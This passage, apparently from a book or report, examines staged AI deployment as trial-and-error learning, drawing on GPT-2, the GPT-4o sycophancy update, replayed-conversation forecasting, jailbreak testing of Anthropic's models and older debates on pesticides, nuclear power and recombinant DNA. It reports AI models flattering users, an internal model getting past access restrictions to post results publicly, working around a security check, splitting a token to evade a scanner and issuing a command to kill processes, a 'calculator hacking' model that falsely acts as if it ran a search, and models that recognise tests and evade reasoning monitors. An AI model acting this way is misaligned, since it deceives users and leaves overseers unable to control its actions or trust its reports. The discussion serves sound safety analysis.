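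A direct test would hide a factor from the participants. Suppose the lemonade stand uses paper cups that soften in hot weather. The weather stays cool while participants test their recipes and turns hot afterward. Participants who ask customers the right question can discover the cause and then buy better cups, an option the program had not shown them before. At the start, the experimenter asks everyone to list whatever might affect sales. The cups are an unk-unk only for participants who leave them off the list.

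The experimenter would assign each participant to one of four responses:

- follow a plan chosen during the cool weather;
- run one stand and revise it;
- test three stands and choose one before the heat arrives;
- run three stands and choose after the heat arrives.

Everyone would have the same budget and pay from it for each stand and each change. In a simple version, the soft cups would reduce every recipe's profits equally. In a complex version, the damage would depend on lemon content, price and location, so the ranking of the recipes could change. Loch and colleagues' recommendations imply that revising one stand should do best in the simple version and choosing late should do best in the complex one. The experimenter would also need versions without the hidden factor, to check that any difference came from the surprise.

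This makes 16 conditions. Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of them takes about 64 people in each, or 1,024 in total. Detecting a change of that size in the difference between the simple and complex versions takes twice as many. Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias had about 20 groups in each condition. Each person could take part only once, because someone who has been surprised by the cups will look for a trick the next time.

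The experimenter would still decide how much damage the cups do and how easily people can find the cause, and these choices could determine which response wins, as they can in a simulation. One remedy is to have several outside teams each invent a hidden factor, and then to assign each participant one of these factors at random without telling the people who analyze the results which one. The conclusions would then depend less on one person's idea of a surprise.

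A field trial could use real surprises instead. Founders would list at the start everything they thought might affect their business, and interviewers would later check the cause of each major change against that list. Camuffo and colleagues already interviewed founders regularly, so this would add little work. Researchers could also randomly assign some founders to test several versions of their product with real customers and others to revise a single version. They could then compare parallel trials with trial-and-error learning without relying on anyone's memory of what had been unforeseeable.

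## What staged AI deployments have revealed

When a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) system, it runs something close to a field trial, with real surprises but no comparison group. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers shape a model's behavior through training instead of writing it line by line, so they have to experiment to find out what a new model does. Many release models in stages, partly to limit the damage from anything they missed.

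### The stages

A developer usually gives access to a model first to its own employees, then to outside testers, some of whom try to make it misbehave, then to selected customers, and then to the general public. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can also stage access to particular abilities, for example by letting vetted security experts use some that it blocks for everyone else.

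| Stage | What the developer can observe | Who can stop it | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nearly everything employees ask and the model does | The developer | Anything the model has done outside the company |
| Outside testers | Deliberate attacks, for a limited time | The developer | Little, if testers keep their findings private |
| Selected customers | Real work by people the developer has vetted | The developer or a government | Damage in the customers' own systems |
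| General release | Usage data, complaints and press reports | The developer or a government | Advice that users have followed, and harm to third parties |
| Downloadable weights | Mostly what other people choose to report | Nobody, once copies have spread | The release itself |

Staged deployment counts as trial-and-error learning only if the developer is willing to change or cancel the next stage because of what it sees. A developer that moves through the stages on fixed dates regardless of the results is following a preset plan.

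### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. It then published four versions of increasing size. The report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this "staged release" left time between versions to analyze risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a scale up to 10.

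| Release in 2019 | Size (millions of parameters) | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | – |
| May | 355 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 | 6.91 |

Three other research groups studied bias in GPT-2, ways to detect its writing, and its possible use by extremists. The last group showed that people could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could still change its plan for the largest version in response to a partner's findings or malicious use of the version it had just released.

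In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full GPT-2 model. People had rated its output only slightly more credible than that of the model released in August, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Other organizations had already released larger models, but OpenAI completed the staged release to give other developers an example of the full process.

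OpenAI had limited means of spotting misuse of GPT-2, because people ran their own copies, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It could look for machine-written text in circulation, but its detector caught only about 95 percent of what the largest version wrote. If 100 out of 10,000 articles came from GPT-2, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human ones, it would flag 590 articles, of which only 95 were machine-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent.

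OpenAI also could not control the pace of release alone. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of the company.

OpenAI had identified malicious use as the main hazard before it first released GPT-2, so the staged release mostly tested a known fear. As far as anyone could tell, that fear did not come true, and OpenAI went ahead with its plan. The case shows that a developer can pause between steps and study the results, but not whether OpenAI would have stopped after bad news, since it received none that it considered serious enough.

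### The dispute over what GPT-2 taught

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. From June 2020 it kept the model on its own computers and let developers send requests to it, so it could monitor their use and cut off their access. After two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. This supports the idea that deployment can reveal hazards that a developer has not listed, though OpenAI was judging its own approach.

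By early 2025 OpenAI had turned the idea into a principle called "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems one after another and uses experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Anyone who expects such a leap can only practice for it by treating today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-2. The company now expects gradual progress and wrote that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

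Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and later accused the company of rewriting history. As Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he said the release of GPT-2 was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. He feared that OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that they would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company stopped shipping.

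The record from 2019 supports Brundage's account of the procedure, since OpenAI published its findings at each step and said in advance what might change its mind. The evidence on the motive is more mixed. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research if it ever built general intelligence, and that OpenAI was creating one. This sounds like practice for later, although people can practice for a danger without expecting it to arrive suddenly.

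The disagreement matters because the same outcome supports opposite lessons. If the caution was a mistake, developers should release sooner next time, but if it was a trial, the absence of visible misuse was its result, which nobody could have known beforehand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, takes the second view and says the point was to test the theory while OpenAI could still turn the model off. That is only partly right about GPT-2, because OpenAI could hold back the next size but could not recall one that people had downloaded. Mowshowitz's distinction between open and closed deployment is more useful, since a developer that keeps the model on its own machines has better options when something goes wrong.

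Critics also questioned the principle of iterative deployment. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, objected that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful behavior before developers have dealt with it.

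### The GPT-4o update

Within two months, OpenAI was surprised by the kind of small, frequent change that Trager had considered favorable. GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out a new version that it expected users to find only subtly different. The model became noticeably sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

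OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, worried about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the favorable test results over these impressions.

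OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

In OpenAI's early assessment, the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. During training, the company scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model toward answers with higher scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

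Harmless changes can add up. In an invented example, a frank answer gets 8 points on the main score and a flattering one gets 5, while on a new score the frank answer gets 5 and the flattering one gets 9.

| Weight of the main score | Weight of new scores | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% (one change) | 25% | 7.25 | 6.0 |
| 50% (two such changes) | 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

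If an engineer tests either change alone, the frank answer still wins. Making both changes reverses the result, which is the kind of surprise that Loch and colleagues attributed to complexity.

Sycophancy was a foreseeable hazard that could have been listed in a risk register. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a whole section against it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on related problems, but the checks that a model had to pass before release did not include a test for it. The closest thing to an unknown unknown was a change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that many now relied on it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

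In the terms of Sommer and Loch's simulation, the A/B test was a small parallel trial of two versions with early selection. It ran with real users, so it met their condition of a realistic environment. It failed because OpenAI measured the wrong payoff. Users can enjoy flattery and still be worse off for it, so a larger test with the same ratings would not have corrected the error.

The problem therefore came to light during general release, after it had reached the public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Not all of them used the new version over those few days, and OpenAI did not estimate how many came to harm. If the update led one in a million of 500 million users to a seriously harmful decision, there would be 500 such decisions, and restoring the old model would not reverse them.

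OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. It also concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch. This weakens the case for relying on gradual change, because a developer may not be able to tell in advance which changes are small.

### Replaying old conversations

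On June 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a method intended to show how a model behaves before anyone depends on it. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write another one (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Language models acting as graders then look for unwanted behavior and count how often it occurs. After release, OpenAI can run the same count on real conversations and compare the results.

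Models often recognize ordinary tests and may behave better as a result. Replaying real conversations also reduces this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled as tests almost all the conventional tests, 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

The researchers studied 20 kinds of unwanted behavior in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a more cautious picture than this figure suggests.

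For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with a simple rule that predicts each behavior will be as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its overall accuracy was no better than the rule's. OpenAI emphasizes the behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation did better for 8 of those 11. But the rule is certain to do badly on those behaviors, because it always predicts no change. A developer also learns only after the release which behaviors have changed, so it can't know beforehand when to trust the simulation more.

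The simulation was better at predicting whether a behavior would increase or decrease. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where a behavior changed substantially and the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. Those tests were right in 7 of the 13, about the same as chance.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had carried out a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A manager who had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have wrongly approved the model based on this forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that a perfect copy of the environment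 would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can find behavior nobody has listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI wrote in one place in its announcement that the simulation was able to surface it before release. According to the paper, however, the researchers ran this analysis after the release, and the audit would have found the behavior. They know of no other significant new misbehavior in the ChatGPT conversations from that period, so this test rests on a single case. A method that finds only a fifth of new behaviors would have a one-in-five chance of passing it. The researchers call the evidence limited.

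OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week.

The more basic limitation is that old conversations reflect what people asked an old model to do. If a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, people will use it in ways the recorded conversations don't contain. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do. They partly extended the method to longer tasks by replaying about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a programming agent. Another language model imitated the agent's tools,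 but the recorded sessions still came from an earlier model.

### The long-running model

One such change in ability was already causing trouble inside OpenAI, which had built a model to work by itself for very long periods. In the spring of 2026, the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group used it internally under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, reports that the model took unwanted actions that the company's evaluations had not revealed, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

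In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public benchmark for training small language models efficiently, and the model found a real improvement. It had been told to share its results only within the company, but it got past restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying.

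A fault that is rare in short tests can become common when a model keeps working through a long task. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of doing something unacceptable at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1 percent in a ten-step test and about 63 percent in a 1,000-step task. OpenAI's problem was worse, because some sequences of actions were unacceptable even though each action looked fine by itself, and many of its controls checked actions one at a time.

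OpenAI calls the failures novel. Its staff had evidently worried about something similar, since they restricted and monitored the model's use from the start. In Loch and colleagues' terms, the company had recognized an area of ignorance without knowing what it would find there. The failures were closer to unforeseeable events than sycophancy was, although a tester might have thought of them by asking what a very persistent model would do when a restriction blocked it. The first incident also occurred during an internal evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure the model's skill at research.

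Internal use therefore caught these failures, and the harm seems to have been small, though it extended beyond the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but several other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, gained a useful technique from it and built on the result. If the post had contained confidential data, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. To check these changes, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited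 access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

That check is better evidence about the old failures than about the next one. Engineers built the safeguards in response to these incidents and then tested them on the same kinds of incidents, much as a team at Circored might confirm that material no longer stuck to a particular pipe. The label "low severity" also calls for some caution. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect.

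### Mythos and Fable

OpenAI had mentioned in its 2025 statement that a developer might limit a dangerous model to trusted users. Anthropic did this the following year with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. According to a summary of the model's documentation, *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026. In April it gave access to selected organizations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

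Anthropic released a similar model to the public on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, lacked some of these barriers. The two forms were not parallel trials in Pich and colleagues' sense, because any flaw in the underlying model would affect both.

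Before the release, Anthropic invited outsiders to search for "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that get around a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a program that paid for jailbreaks found no universal one, meaning one that works on many kinds of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one during a short initial test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could detect them before people used them widely. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

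Three days later, the U.S. government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those among its own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's legal summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for all customers. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 a few days before the end of the month, then lifted the controls entirely. General access began to return on July 1.

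*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a particular jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 87 percent. Anthropic's plan to detect repeated attempts is therefore as important as the classifier's block rate.

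Anthropic had listed jailbreaks as a hazard, tested for them and expected them to recur, so the surprises were the particular technique and the government's response. None of these accounts reports an attack that used the technique. The immediate harm was to customers, who lost access to both models for more than two weeks. Until then, the decision to stop a general release had rested mainly with developers, but the government showed that it could force a halt within days. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

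Anthropic has kept the two-track arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, with version 5.2 in November, organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted form through recently expanded verification programs. Selected access, which Anthropic first presented as a step toward general release, has thus become a lasting arrangement for some abilities.

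### What developers choose to publish

Most of what outsiders know about these surprises comes from the companies that had them. OpenAI had little choice about explaining the GPT-4o update, because users were already complaining in public. It had more choice about whether to disclose the problems with the long-running model, and its report omits much that a researcher would want, including how many employees used the model, how many incidents occurred and how long the pause lasted. Outsiders could see the public post, but they would probably not have learned of the other incidents if OpenAI had kept quiet.

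Selective publication can make staged deployment look better than it is. Suppose developers have 20 serious surprises, catch 10 during internal use and discover the other 10 only after the public does. If they publish 8 early catches and 2 late ones, readers will conclude that internal use catches 80 percent of surprises, when the true figure is 50 percent. Selective publication could also make staged deployment look worse than it is, because late discoveries tend to become public whether or not the company wants them to, while early catches can stay private.

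The companies also interpret their own cases. OpenAI wrote that the pause reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and it concluded from GPT-4o that real use helps it spot problems its tests miss. A company can count a failure in the method's favor, either as a success if it caught the failure early or as a lesson if it caught it late. To test the method, a developer would have to say beforehand what result would count against it. Williams and colleagues recommend a version of this for known misbehavior, in which developers publish their forecasts in the safety documents that accompany a new model and later publish the rates they observed. Outsiders could then see a 21-fold error without waiting for the company to write an article about it.

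## Whether trial and error can work against AI hazards

Developers defend staged release as a way of learning from mistakes, but those mistakes may harm people who never agreed to take part. In the 1980s political scientists studied the same problem in pesticides, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, and disagreed about how far a society should rely on trial and error.

### What it takes to learn from harmful mistakes

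Trial and error worked for one hazard of early pesticides and failed for another. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report in *Averting Catastrophe* that beekeepers noticed their bees were dying soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Entomologists tested whether the spray was responsible by putting a net over a tree with bees in it and spraying as usual, which killed a high percentage of the bees. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly followed the advice. But arsenic from the sprays was building up in the soil. A few early tests gave cause for concern, but more reassuring results got wider publicity. By the 1920s some orchard soils held more than 40 times the natural amount of arsenic, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive.

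Morone and Woodhouse conclude that ordinary trial and error works well only if the effects of errors are bearable and clear feedback arrives fairly soon. A few years earlier, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, had set similar conditions. In a passage quoted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), he called a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake's costs are small and quick to remove.

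These requirements become more specific if one follows a staged release from the first user to the next launch.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | The developer takes the trial for a success |
| They notice it soon | Harm builds up before anyone corrects the cause |
| The harm is limited | One trial can cost more than all its lessons are worth |
| The harm is reversible | Fixing the product does not help the people it has already hurt |
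| Someone is free and willing to change course | The developer learns the lesson but does not use it |
| The lesson holds at the next stage | The fix protects people from the last hazard, not the next one |

When harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the case for staging is strong even if these conditions hold only some of the time. Suppose a hidden fault injures one user in 10,000. A trial with a million users would injure 100 people, and a release to 500 million would injure 50,000. Assume there is a 50 percent chance each that the developer notices the fault, that it then acts in time, and that the fix still works at full scale. The chance of all three is one in eight, so the trial prevents an average of 6,250 injuries.

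The calculation compares staged release with releasing the model to everyone at once, but critics of staged release often compare it with further testing or not building the model. The calculation also assumes that a small trial can do only a little harm. This is reasonable when the hazard is bad advice, but not when the model could help a single user start an epidemic.

### Resilience or prevention

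The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more confident in trial and error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that learning from errors and recovering from them, which he called resilience, is usually better than trying to prevent harm in advance, which he called anticipation. Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. A team facing unk-unks can do neither. Wildavsky also stressed that a regulator who forbids every trial that might cause harm will block discoveries that would have made people safer.

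Opponents of AI regulation have used this argument. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) applied it to California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

Short agreed that some risks are necessary for long-term safety, but he objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society and paid little attention to who received them. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests lead to the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and he warned that damage to the biosphere might be approaching the point where it is irreversible. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but nobody knows beforehand whether an unforeseen hazard will cause harm on that scale.

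Morone and Woodhouse thought waiting for errors was an unpromising way to regulate technologies that could endanger billions of people. But they did not want to replace trial and error with calculation, because analysts rarely have the information they need. They recommended taking precautions first, so that any errors would be bearable, and then learning from experience. Their best example was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the 1970s regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest based on their estimated danger. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios in the laboratory, and regulators relaxed the rules as reassuring results came in.

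With this approach, people do not have to choose entirely between resilience and anticipation. A sealed laboratory limits the damage from an organism whether or not anyone has predicted how it might cause harm, just as spare time in a schedule absorbs delays whose causes nobody predicted. People can therefore prepare for an unforeseen hazard as long as the preparation does not depend on knowing what it is.

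Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, combines these ideas in 16 conditions for introducing a new technology, which he regards as an experiment on society. One condition is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. He takes gradual expansion from the philosopher Karl Popper and flexibility from Collingridge. Wildavsky is his source for the rule that an experiment should not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.

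He also addresses fairness. He asks that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment and that the people affected be able to influence it and withdraw from it. He does not require everyone's individual consent, because this would give each person a veto, and because nobody can supply full information about unknown risks. Withdrawal is not always possible with AI, since a person who stops using a chatbot is still exposed to the risk that a stranger will use a model to attack a hospital's computers.

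### Noticing harm in time

Suppose a developer sees no harm in 10,000 independent uses of a model. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below that figure. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 300,000 harms in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show this. Lowering the upper bound to one in a billion would take about 3 billion harmless uses.

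The bound gets worse if the observations are less informative than they look.

| What the developer observed without seeing harm | Upper bound on the rate | Harms this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent uses, in which it would notice any harm | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| The same uses, but it would notice only one harm in ten | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100 users who each did the same thing 100 times | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
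| Other kinds of users, or an earlier version of the model | None | Unknown |

The last row describes most staged releases to some extent. Vetted customers differ from the general public, and developers often change a model between stages. Earlier results are still useful if the changes are small, but the statistics alone don't establish that, so someone has to argue for it.

The second row often applies because harms emerge slowly. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence of DDT's harmful effects took some 25 years to accumulate, and that the evidence on lead and asbestos took even longer. If years of relying on a chatbot made people more isolated, a month-long trial would miss it. Developers that replace their models every few months may never observe the long-term effects of any one model.

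Even quick feedback can be ambiguous. If crime falls after a police department changes its tactics, the cause may be the economy or the weather. Morone and Woodhouse suggest pilot programs as a partial remedy. AI developers can run these more easily than a police department can, because they can give a new model to a random half of their users and compare the two groups. But they also have to measure the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

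Models' ability to recognize tests also weakens the evidence. If a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognizes, 10,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 1,000 real uses. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

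Models can also get past monitoring during ordinary work. When a security scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using a password-like token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later. OpenAI reports that the model explained what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning. This made the evasion easier to find, but developers can't count on every model to explain itself. The recombinant DNA researchers did not have this problem, since bacteria can't recognize a safety test and change their behavior in response.

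### Keeping harm limited and reversible

A developer can reduce many kinds of harm, without having to list them in advance, by limiting the number of users, giving a model fewer powers and keeping its weights private. These precautions are less reliable if the model can find its own way past them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal use is therefore a trial that can harm outsiders.

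Restoring an earlier version does not undo the harm, and van de Poel asks for compensation where harm is irreversible. Compensation is difficult when the developer doesn't know who was affected, and impossible when the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer.

A release can also change how other companies behave. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that greatly increased interest in language models and spending on them. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off a month later, but competitors would still have remembered what they had seen, so the test of one product permanently changed the conditions for every later test. People disagree about whether the effect on competitors was harmful.

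Morone and Woodhouse found little useful advice for situations where errors could be catastrophic and feedback is unavailable. One partial answer came from aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers practice for emergencies in simulations. OpenAI's replays of old conversations follow a similar idea.

### Being free and willing to change course

Collingridge called the central difficulty the dilemma of control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time those effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, a designer in 1908 could easily have changed the automobile but could not have predicted its effect on air quality. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the effects of a technology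 often become clear only as people deploy it and build it into social and economic life.

Staged deployment aims to get information while change is still easy. It often works in a narrow sense, as when OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. Change becomes harder once hospitals, banks and software companies have built their operations around a model. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping older versions available and helping customers switch between them. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to errors, and relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. The AI industry has moved away from the last recommendation by concentrating on a few very large models.

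Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without forecasting how frequent and severe mistakes will be. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. The objection is sound if people know nothing, but AI developers usually know something. They can tell that a model that works alone for days with internet access is more dangerous than one that suggests recipes, even if they can't say what it will do, so they can spend more on monitoring the first.

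A developer that can stop may still not want to. Mowshowitz supports staged deployment under present conditions, but only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning from deployed systems also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The strategy may still be right, but this makes a decision to release weak evidence that the company has found the model safe. OpenAI paused its long-running model, but stopping a popular product would cost much more.

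Outside evaluators who can see a company's internal work could make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such arrangements help outsiders learn about problems that a company might otherwise keep quiet, but knowing about a problem doesn't give them the authority to stop a release.

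### Whether the lesson lasts

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on each model resembling the one before. In its 2025 statement, the company also said that gradual releases give society time to adapt. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI added that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. This is a good argument against relying only on tests before release, and those problems support it.

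The history of nuclear power shows that scaling up a technology can make its most important precaution unreliable, even if the design stays much the same. Early regulators relied on a strong containment building to hold in the radioactive material after even the worst credible accident. As reactors grew larger in the 1960s, regulators realized that they could no longer guarantee this, according to Morone and Woodhouse. They switched to preventing accidents, and research on core melts stopped because the new safeguards were supposed to rule them out.

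Mowshowitz expects similar breaks in AI. He argues that a new ability may defeat existing safeguards and at the same time make their failure more dangerous. For example, a developer may learn from several models that a monitor catches nearly all attempts to break the rules. That will stop being true with the first model that can deceive the monitor, and the monitor's records will not show the change.

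The number of generations also limits what experience can prove. Reactor regulators once proposed a safety goal under which the yearly probability of an accident that killed one person living near a plant should be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that 100 reactors met this goal would take about 300 years without such an accident. AI developers collect data on individual uses much faster. But if the danger is that a new generation of models has some disastrous tendency, each generation counts as only one trial, however many people use it. After ten harmless generations, the upper bound on the chance of disaster in the next one would still be about 26 percent at the same confidence level, assuming that the next one resembles the others.

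### Competing developers as parallel trials

Several companies are releasing rival models at the same time. This resembles selectionism on the scale of an industry, except that no manager chooses among the trials and the companies' approaches are not very distinct.

Most leading developers train similar networks on overlapping collections of text, so a fault in one company's model may well be present in the others. Developers' models can also pick up one another's discoveries. After OpenAI's long-running model publicly posted its training technique, an outside company evaluated a rival model, Opus 4.7, on the same benchmark. OpenAI notes that Opus 4.7 found the technique during the evaluation, used it and credited the post. Flawed ideas can spread the same way. Wildavsky himself accepted that backups reduce risk only if they fail independently.

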